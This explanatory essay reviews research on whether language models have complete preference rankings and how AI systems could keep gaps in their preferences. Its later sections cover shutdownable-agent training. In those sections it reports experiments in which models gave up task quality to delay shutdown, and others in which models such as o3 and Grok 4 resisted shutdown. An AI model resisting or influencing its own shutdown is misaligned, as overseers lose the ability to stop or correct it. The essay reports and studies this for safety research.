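In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and showed pairs of them to 23 language models. Each model had to choose the state of the world it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and recorded how often each outcome won. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they tested only some, focusing on pairs that seemed close based on earlier answers.

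They then gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a spread σ, as if its appeal varied from one occasion to the next:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ is again the area under a bell curve. Close means or wide spreads make the choice uncertain.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the stamp collector's. Larger models also answered more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

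*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities still predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. But the rankings had little or no effect on the quality of the models' work. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Blind judges preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome over the text for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time.

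Asking models for numbers instead of choices doesn't reveal a single scale either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, a 2026 paper, tested whether one utility measured in dollars could account for six models' numerical answers to different kinds of question. It could not, and the answers sometimes conflicted on which of two offers was better.

### What a good fit leaves open

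How consistently someone chooses is a poor measure of whether their ranking is complete. Someone choosing between two identical bowls of ice cream may pick each one half the time, even though they have a complete ranking that puts the bowls level. Someone whose ranking doesn't cover a pair of options may still pick the same one every time out of habit if forced to choose.

Other measures have a similar weakness, since a model can answer consistently without expressing a preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) measures how complete a model's preferences are by how consistently it picks the same option when the order is switched. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most of its models and transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1, but also notes that models with high completeness don't necessarily treat two identical portfolios alike.

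Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when a model didn't consistently choose one option, it often gave the same letter regardless of the order in which the options appeared. They interpret this as expressing indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000.

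This shows that the habit of answering "A" is compatible with sensible preferences, but an agent with a gap in its ranking could respond the same way, because an extra $7,000 is a large improvement. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car. Mazeika and colleagues offer as further evidence of indifference that averaging the answers from the two orders improved the fit of the utility model, but averaging would also turn a gap into a 50–50 split.

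A good fit doesn't rule out gaps either. The rater described earlier always picks A+ over A but picks at random between either of them and B. Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce those choices, but a model with a separate spread for each option nearly can. For example, A could have a mean of 0 and A+ a mean of 0.2, each with a spread of 0.05, while B has a mean of 0.1 and a spread of 5. The formula then predicts that A+ beats A 99.8 per cent of the time and that both comparisons with B are within a percentage point of 50–50. The means still rank B between A and A+, as the Bradley–Terry scores do.

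### A test for one noisy ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the assumption of a single ranking directly. They gave seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) four tasks with 50 items each:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, in dilemmas from an experiment called the Moral Machine
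- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Each model compared every pair repeatedly, under four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If it has one ranking and is equally error-prone about every item, A ranks above B and so is at least as far above C as B is. The model should then pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, it falls short by 20 percentage points.

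Small shortfalls can occur by chance, so Chawla and colleagues estimated how large they would be if each model chose from a single ranking. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The odds of choosing the higher of two items could depend in any way on the distance between them, provided a greater distance never lowered those odds. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the fitted ranking and compared the shortfalls with the real ones. The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly all cases, and the result held when they analysed each wording and order separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

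The size of the effect varied widely. With wording and order fixed, OLMo 3 7B's average shortfall on the moral dilemmas was typically about 9 percentage points larger than a single ranking would produce. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was 0.02 points, so one ranking describes those choices almost perfectly even though the test rejects it.

Failing the test also rules out less than it may seem to, because the test assumes equal noise for every item. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 4 for X and 0.5 for the other two. By Mazeika and colleagues' formula, X beats Y 60 per cent of the time, Y beats Z 92 per cent of the time, and X beats Z only 69 per cent of the time. These choices fail the test although they come from a single ranking. The utility model in *Utility Engineering* can therefore produce such failures, although Chawla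 and colleagues count it among the models their result rules out.

An agent with a gap can also fail this condition. The condition requires the rater who picks A+ over A every time and A over B half the time to pick A+ over B every time, but the rater does so only half the time.

### Several rankings in one network

Chawla and colleagues propose that a network's choices reflect several rankings, each internally consistent. In their mixture model, every answer comes from one of up to five rankings, drawn at random with fixed weights. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts that ranking into the odds of choosing one option over another, except that some answers are coin flips. They summarise the weights π as an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ π ln π), which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

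The human answers to the moral dilemmas were fitted with three rankings weighted 59, 26 and 15 per cent, which gives an effective number of 2.57 rankings. The most common ranking gave priority to sparing children and pregnant women, and the second gave priority to sparing doctors and executives over them. The table gives the effective numbers for the language models. An asterisk marks an estimate for which the fitting procedure converged poorly.

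| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

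The extra rankings improve some predictions. When the researchers held back all the comparisons of certain pairs, the mixture of rankings predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

The exact numbers are less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 is close to the maximum of 5 that the statistical model allows, and in simulations with known rankings, the method became less accurate when there were five. The result therefore doesn't establish that DeepSeek has five moral outlooks. Gemma 4 31B has an effective number of 1.00 on the moral dilemmas, but its choices there still failed the test for a single noisy ranking. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain that failure, perhaps noise that differs between items.

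The factual tasks give the strongest reason not to equate several rankings with several sets of values. An isotope has one half-life, yet it takes more than four rankings to describe Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about half-lives. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, but it comes third in two of DeepSeek's rankings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, but attribute the rankings in the moral task to plural values. They may be right, but an unstable grasp of the dilemmas could produce similar numbers.

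Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures of rankings. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two violations of moral principles was worse, and read the probability of each answer from the model's output. Any mixture of rankings must satisfy a weaker condition than strong stochastic transitivity. If 70 per cent of the rankings drawn from a mixture place A above B and 80 per cent place B above C, at least 50 per cent must do both, so A must beat C at least half the time.

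Wasson and colleagues tested 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer for every pair, but the model followed a ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair in only 8. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. Reversing the order in which the violations appeared changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases.

When the researchers averaged the answers across all the sets, however, four of the five models seemed to have nearly the same clear moral ranking. For three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. This casts doubt on rankings fitted to averaged answers, including those in *Utility Engineering*. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixtures to choices pooled across wordings and orders, so some of their rankings may reflect how the question was asked.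 The models in Wasson and colleagues' experiment answered without reasoning first, though, and might answer more consistently if they did.

### Improving one of the options

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) comes closest to a small-improvement test. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, had a language model write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A sequence of versions passed if the model being tested never chose a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one.

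On average, 59.5 per cent of sequences passed. But when two versions of the same outcome appeared side by side, the models picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99 per cent of the time, but only 41.3 per cent of its sequences passed. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by at least 17 points, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score.

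Ajayi and colleagues regard a failure as incoherence, because the model seems to prefer A+ to A and A to B, but B to A+. But a model with no preference about B can produce the same pattern when it is forced to choose. If such a model picks at random, its rate will vary around 50 per cent and almost certainly dip somewhere, so it fails. If it always picks the option labelled "A", averaging the two orders gives a flat 50 per cent, so it passes.

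Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, 80.1 per cent, but its choices against other outcomes hardly changed as the versions improved. This is consistent with either a gap or a firm preference that the improvements were too small to overturn.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) instead varied the severity of a penalty. Models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion or reduced computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The researchers tested eight models on six such consequences and ran each prompt 50 times at every level.

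Of the 48 combinations, 23 showed a statistically significant link between the level and the choice, but only 5 met the researchers' standard for meaningful coherence. In 26 there was no detectable trade-off. Mikaelson and colleagues see little sign of unified preferences in these results. But the prompt gave maximising points as the goal, so a model that always chose 3 may just have been following instructions. It could also have had a complete ranking with points above everything else on offer.

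### Letting the model answer "neither"

A model may answer very differently when it can decline to choose. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o also ranked countries when it had to use a four-point scale with no midpoint, but consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality when the scale had a neutral option. The forced ranking is therefore weak evidence of a settled view about what lives are worth, though it might still reflect a slight leaning.

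The effect doesn't always appear. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, adding the answer "Prefer not to answer" rarely shifted the models' choices among the other answers by more than 5 percentage points.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These two answers made up between 48.2 and 100 per cent of each model's answers. When they were excluded, the remaining answers better matched how the models chose in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the value rankings from the comparisons and from the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Many of the comparisons had apparently added more noise than information when models were forced to pick one value.

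However, neither answer is evidence of a gap in the ranking. "Equal Preference" expresses indifference. Someone who can rank every concrete case could still sensibly reply "Depends", because truthfulness may matter more in one case and privacy in another.

Models may also misreport gaps in a preference ranking. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking didn't determine the answer, all four nearly always chose the bundle containing the person's favourite item, even if that was the only item in it and the other bundle had twenty. Their answers seldom identified this as an assumption. In another task, the option "not enough information" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unanswerable questions but led Claude 4.5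 Sonnet to choose it for answerable ones too. These questions were about someone else's preferences, but a model that makes such mistakes may be no better at describing its own.

### What a decisive test would measure

To find a gap in a model's ranking, researchers would need to improve both options in small steps. Suppose a model nearly always picks A+ over A and B+ over B, but A+ doesn't reliably beat B and B+ doesn't reliably beat A. That would rule out indifference between A and B. Researchers could then measure how wide the gap is by increasing each improvement until the model reliably chose the improved option. They would have to report the results for each question wording and option order separately, since averaging can create a ranking that no single set of answers contains.

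The same pattern could come from several rankings, so the test should also ask the model linked questions within one conversation. If each conversation draws on a single ranking, a model that picks B over A+ should then pick B over A, and its answers in each conversation should form a complete ranking, though the ranking may differ between conversations. Chawla and colleagues collected each comparison separately, so we can't tell from their data whether this happens. A model might also stay consistent only because it can see its earlier answers, much as the donor can avoid waste by keeping a record.

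It would help to offer the model five answers: A is better, B is better, they are equally good, neither is better and they are not equal, and "I can't tell". The researchers could check that the model uses these properly by including identical options, pairs with an obvious winner, and pairs where a crucial fact is missing. If the model gives the fourth answer about two identical job offers, for example, that answer isn't evidence of a gap in its ranking. Supplying a missing fact should resolve the model's uncertainty, but it should not remove a gap.

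Because Zhou and Ackerman's rankings failed to predict how well the models worked, the test should also cover decisions the model makes as an agent. If a model neither prefers one of two holidays nor ranks them as equal, it should still book the cheaper of two identical flights without asking, but it might leave the choice of holiday to the user.

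## Can an AI system be built to keep gaps in its preferences?

An AI assistant might book the cheaper of two identical flights but leave the choice of holiday to its user. To do this, it has to distinguish a tie from a hard choice, which it can't do with a single score. Designers can give the system several scores or have people decide whenever a choice is hard. A gap can also be a safety measure. For example, researchers have trained language models to have no preference about when they are shut down.

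### Several reward models that have to agree

Wang suggests building an agent from several reward models that weigh its objectives slightly differently. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options equally, the agent is indifferent between them. If they score different options highest, the agent treats the choice as hard. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person in two minds to a jury in which each juror holds one permissible ranking.

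His choice between Lisbon and Barcelona shows how this works. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for price and 5 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 5 and 8. One reward model gives price 45 per cent of the weight, and another gives it 55 per cent.

| Option | Price weighted 45% | Price weighted 55% | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 6.35 | 6.65 | 6.35 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper (8.2 for price) | 6.44 | 6.76 | 6.44 |
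| Lisbon, much cheaper (9 for price) | 6.80 | 7.20 | 6.80 |
| Barcelona | 6.65 | 6.35 | 6.35 |

The two models rank Lisbon and Barcelona differently. Both rank a slightly cheaper Lisbon option above the original, but still only one ranks it above Barcelona, so the design passes the small-improvement test. With a large enough discount, both rank Lisbon above Barcelona.

Wang contrasts this with robust optimisation, an engineering method for finding plans that work well even when some of the numbers are uncertain. Robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights, whereas his ensemble uses a set of separate, precise ones. This matters little because, as with the donor's projects, only the two ends of the range determine whether one option wins throughout. More importantly, robust optimisation assumes that one weight is correct but unknown, whereas his ensemble assumes that no single weight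 is correct. Maximin, a common robust method, fails the small-improvement test because it would treat the two cities as tied at 6.35 and switch to Lisbon as soon as the price fell slightly.

An ensemble's output doesn't show why its members disagree. If engineers train several reward models on the same small dataset, the models may disagree only because the data were too sparse, and more data would bring them together. The ensemble can detect gaps only if the differences between its models reflect trade-offs that are all permissible, and someone has to decide which trade-offs those are. If the range is too narrow, the agent will settle choices that it should have flagged. If it is too wide, the agent will treat almost every choice as hard. Wang expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive than a single model. He explores the design only as a concept, without testing it.

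### Letting raters abstain

Raters could help set the range of weights if they could report that they can't compare two options, as Benavoli and colleagues recommend. A traveller who firmly prefers the much cheaper Lisbon trip to Barcelona rules out any weight on price below about 0.43. If the traveller declines to rank Lisbon at its original price against Barcelona, developers have a reason to keep weights on both sides of 0.5, where the two trips tie.

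A simpler method would be to give each option one score and have the system abstain whenever two scores are close. Suppose Lisbon scores 0, Barcelona 1 and the slightly cheaper Lisbon 2, and the system abstains unless two scores differ by more than 1. It then ranks the cheaper Lisbon above Lisbon but abstains on both comparisons with Barcelona, which is the small-improvement pattern.

This method fails if the traveller prefers each city at a discount to the same city at full price, but can't rank either discounted city against the other city at full price. Each discount must then add more than 1 point, so together they add more than 2. But discounted Lisbon can score at most 1 point more than full-price Barcelona, and discounted Barcelona at most 1 point more than full-price Lisbon. These two differences have the same total as the two discounts, so that total would have to be both more than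 2 and at most 2. No single set of scores with a fixed margin can therefore reproduce the traveller's judgements, but the two reward models in the table can.

Either method depends on raters abstaining only when they have no ranking, and not because they lack information or are just tired.

### Passing hard choices to people

A hard choice still has to be settled after a machine detects it. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines should recognise hard choices and leave them to people, because she thinks a coin toss is not a proper response to options that are on a par.

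*Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang 2025), a workshop draft, develops this into a design called the Parity Framework. Decision-making programs currently have three acceptable outputs: choose one option, choose the other, or toss a coin. The framework adds a fourth, which is to report that the choice is hard. Chang also wants programs to work from judgements of value (for example, that a candidate is productive) instead of proxies such as a candidate's resemblance to past employees. A recruitment program that Amazon once developed used that proxy and marked down applications that mentioned women's clubs.

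In her main example, a program finds that Arun is the more productive candidate for a job and Bing the more creative, and reports that they are on a par. The hiring committee can either commit to productivity on the firm's behalf or drift, which means choosing Arun without making that commitment. If it commits, the program makes productivity just important enough for Arun to rank first and leaves its other rankings unchanged. If it drifts, the program records the choice but still counts the pair as a hard case.

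Suppose Arun scores 8 for productivity and 5 for creativity, Bing scores 5 and 8, and the weight on productivity can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Arun is better only if the weight is above 0.5, so committing to productivity removes every weight up to 0.5. When the program later compares Charlie, who scores 7 and 6, with Delicia, who scores 6 and 7, Charlie wins, although the two would have been a hard case before the commitment. Chang welcomes such effects because she thinks people's values develop through their commitments. The procedure resembles Williams's rule of striking out precisifications, and under both, each commitment may close other gaps.

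If the program in this example had already classed Charlie and Delicia as a hard case, it couldn't put Arun ahead without changing that result, because both comparisons depend on whether the weight is above 0.5. To keep both results, the program would need something more flexible than a range of weights. In the draft, Chang reports that the philosopher Kit Fine is working on a mathematics of approximate differences in value, and that engineers are using a UK grant for AI safety research to build versions of the model.

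Chang insists that the committee must really commit. On her view, the act of committing creates the reason to choose Arun, so even a program that could perfectly predict the commitment couldn't supply it. Someone who doubts that commitments create reasons could still want the committee to decide, because its members have to answer for the result.

### Goodman's hard limit

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from Chang's theory. He argues that machine learning relies on single-number objectives, which can't represent options that are on a par, so AI can't resolve hard choices and people shouldn't ask it to.

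Goodman's example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 60 of 100 female applicants and 40 of 100 male applicants are qualified, and a firm hires exactly those people. Qualified women and men are equally likely to be hired, which satisfies one definition of fairness. But the firm hires 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men, which violates another definition, which requires female and male applicants to be equally likely to be hired. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three common fairness conditions are, in general, incompatible. He concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them.

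The proof shows that the definitions conflict, but not that they are on a par, since one might be clearly better for hiring and another for setting bail. Goodman's argument about single numbers is also incomplete, because Wang's ensemble leaves some options unranked even though each of its members uses a single number. The remaining claim, that only people can commit, depends more on Chang's account of commitment than on any limit of machine learning.

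Wang objects that Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI she means, and that Goodman covers only some kinds of machine learning. Neither discusses the fact that an advanced language model can call a choice hard and explain what favours each option. Wang also thinks Chang assumes that machines should face hard choices because people do. She defines hard choices in terms of reasons, and he doubts that any current AI responds to reasons. A driving program may always choose the path that spares a pedestrian, but on his view it doesn't do so for a reason. He also complains that neither philosopher offers a constructive proposal, which is harder to sustain against Chang's 2025 draft.

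Asking people also takes time. If one decision in twenty is hard, a committee that makes 200 appointments a year would have to discuss ten of them, which is manageable. A car that chose a path ten times a second would have to consult its driver every two seconds. Wang expects similar problems in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. Chang accepts that her design may be too slow for some purposes, and suggests that the more hard choices a field contains, the less suitable it is for AI. That is plausible for placing children in foster care but less so for driving, because human drivers don't stop to deliberate over hard choices either.

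### Should a system settle hard choices itself?

When nobody is available to ask, a system that has detected a hard choice can pick at random. Wang considers whether it could instead revise its own objectives until it prefers one option. Only revising its objectives would resolve the choice, because after a random pick the system still has no preference. Sartre's student might have resolved his choice by thinking about what he cared about most, and doing so would have changed him as a person.

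Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI system do this as people do. Some programs modify their own reward functions, but they follow learning rules that people designed for people's purposes. Wang's standard may be too strict. An agent that writes "put architecture before price" in its notes and then acts on it has changed what guides its choices, even though people designed the note-taking. It is unclear how much more independence a resolution needs.

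Wang gives three reasons why developers might not want such systems. A system that changes its objectives might come to pursue something people don't want, its decisions would be harder to explain, and some trade-offs may be for people alone to make. His main reason in favour is accountability. Random picking weakens the link between an agent's internal states and what it does, so if people ever hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, the agents may have to resolve them. He admits that most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable, and he doesn't reach an overall verdict.

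The argument from accountability seems weak, because an agent that decides to toss a coin could be accountable for that decision. Wang also accepts random picking for choices like the one between Lisbon and Barcelona. The only remaining cases are important choices that nobody has time to make, where a badly revised objective could do the most harm.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

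An agent can often achieve more by running for longer, which may give it a reason to resist being switched off. Thornley proposes training agents to have a gap in their preferences between shutting down earlier and later. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call the intended pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. The agent should prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, but never prefer one trajectory to another of a different length.

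An agent's preferences can be defined by its behaviour. It prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Random choice can also indicate indifference, but an indifferent agent would start to prefer an option once that option was improved. An agent with a gap in its preferences would choose at random between a short run that collects one coin and a long run that collects two, and would still do so if the long run collected three or any larger number, even though it prefers more coins to fewer when the runs are the same length.

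Thornley and colleagues address the worry that an agent like this would resist shutdown half the time. They reply that, outside training, the agent chooses between gambles, because it can't be certain when it will be shut down. They argue that POST, together with some other plausible conditions, makes the agent neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. More exactly, if two gambles allow the same lengths, and one is better at some length and at least as good at every other, a neutral agent always chooses that one.

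Suppose an agent has a 65 per cent chance of shutdown after 60,000 steps, when its work would score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of shutdown after 110,000 steps, when it would score 9. It could spend effort on a script that raises the chance of the later shutdown to 75 per cent, but its work would then score only 1 at the earlier shutdown or 7 at the later one. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent won't write it because it makes the work worse at both shutdown times. If the script left both scores unchanged, neutrality wouldn't settle the choice. A neutral agent would write the script if it improved the work at both times.

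### Rewarding variety

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent repeats the same task several times but can't tell which attempt it is on. On attempt *i*, it earns

reward = λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *c* is the value of the coins it collects and *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. *N* is the number of earlier attempts with that length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

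Dividing by *m* removes any advantage of a longer run, so collecting two coins out of a possible two earns as much as three out of three. The other factor rewards varying the length of the run. Suppose there are two possible lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. The first attempt earns 1. On the second, repeating the same length earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, and switching earns 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05.

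An agent that always chooses the same length therefore earns about 1.95 over two attempts. Alternating would earn 2.05, but the agent can't do that without knowing which attempt it is on, so the best it can do is choose each length half the time, for an average of about 2.00. Thornley and colleagues prove that, with more than one attempt, every policy that maximises this reward chooses between lengths as randomly as possible and collects as much as possible given the length.

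In tests of the method, simple agents moved around small grids, collecting coins. Each grid had a button that postponed the end of the run. The agents learned both to collect coins effectively and to vary how long the run lasted, and they needed few extra runs compared with agents trained on an ordinary reward.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models. On grids not seen in training, networks trained with DReST collected about 74 per cent of the coins available for the length they chose, while networks trained with an ordinary reward collected 64 to 67 per cent. The ordinary networks had done better on the training grids, and the researchers suspect that choosing at random protected the DReST networks from overfitting.

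### Do language models become neutral?

The October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports language-model experiments that the researchers reran after finding that the order of the options had partly driven some earlier results. They trained four models on 2,048 written scenarios. In one scenario, a model could produce an analysis scoring 5 or 3 if it was shut down after 50,000 steps, or 9 or 7 if it was shut down after 100,000. The model was meant to choose sometimes the 5 and sometimes the 9, and to avoid the 3 and the 7.

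On new tasks, all four models varied the length much more than models trained with an ordinary reward, and they nearly always chose the better work for whichever length they chose. They still varied the length when the researchers kept the options in the same order.

The researchers then gave the models a kind of choice that hadn't appeared in training, such as whether to write the script that delays shutdown. The table shows how often each model gave something up to influence shutdown after ordinary training and after DReST training. In the low-gain test, influencing shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

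| Model | Main test, ordinary | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, ordinary | Low-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST lowered every rate at which the models gave something up to influence shutdown, but a neutral agent's rate would be zero. On the main test, all four models still did this in about two-thirds of their answers or more.

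If the training had only made the models more random, their rates would have moved towards 50 per cent but not below it, so the low-gain result for Qwen3-14B is evidence that the training did more than that. (Granite's rate fell only just below 50 per cent.) The models still took the action in at least 95 per cent of answers, to the nearest per cent, when it improved their work at one or more lengths and harmed it at none. They took it in at most 8 per cent when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. So the training seems to generalise in the intended direction. But these are small models answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns, and the researchers have not yet tested agents that work in realistic software.

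### What the gap costs

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button and collect 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button every time. An agent trained with DReST presses it half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average. Both count as fully useful on Thornley and colleagues' measure, because each collects every coin available in the run length it chooses. The loss has no upper limit, since the long run could contain any number of coins.

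Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning with a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will be better off if you haven't paid, whether or not you are jailed, so you shouldn't pay. This leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely. The POST agent similarly does its best for each length and ignores its influence on the length.

The proposal's defenders accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, but Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and the researchers plan to test this. In real use, a neutral agent wouldn't choose at random whether to finish its work, but it would refuse to make even a tiny sacrifice for a much better chance of having time to finish. The design aims for this refusal as a safeguard against bad goals, but it is a drawback when the agent's goals are good.

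The case for accepting the loss is stronger if resistance to shutdown is hard to prevent in other ways, but Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown it to be very hard. He is concerned with agents whose actions would cause an existential catastrophe. He discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a series of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered this to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested by explaining how to comply.

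Thorstad also thinks that Thornley's shutdown theorem leaves out the effect of a request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and the request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous. This works only if the agent cares about people's wishes, and POST is meant as a safeguard for when training has failed to produce such an agent. The objection is therefore strongest against using POST in systems that already respond well to requests.

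Even as a safeguard, POST has limits. If creating other agents would serve its goals however long a run lasted, a POST agent would create them, and they might not share its lack of preference between runs of different lengths. Training an agent to satisfy POST reliably may also be as hard as giving it good goals. Thornley expects it to be easier, because developers can easily observe how long a run lasts and reward the agent accurately.

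Benavoli and colleagues favour a different solution, strict priority. An agent could rank allowing shutdown above everything else, so that no gain in its work could make up for a loss on that criterion. This doesn't require a gap, because an agent that uses a second criterion only to break ties on the first can still rank every pair of options. The approach gives up the assumption that a large enough gain on one criterion can outweigh a small loss on another. Such an agent could press the button for 100 coins whenever its developers allowed it. But if almost everything it did slightly changed the chance that a shutdown would succeed, the first criterion would decide almost every choice, whatever the effect on its work.
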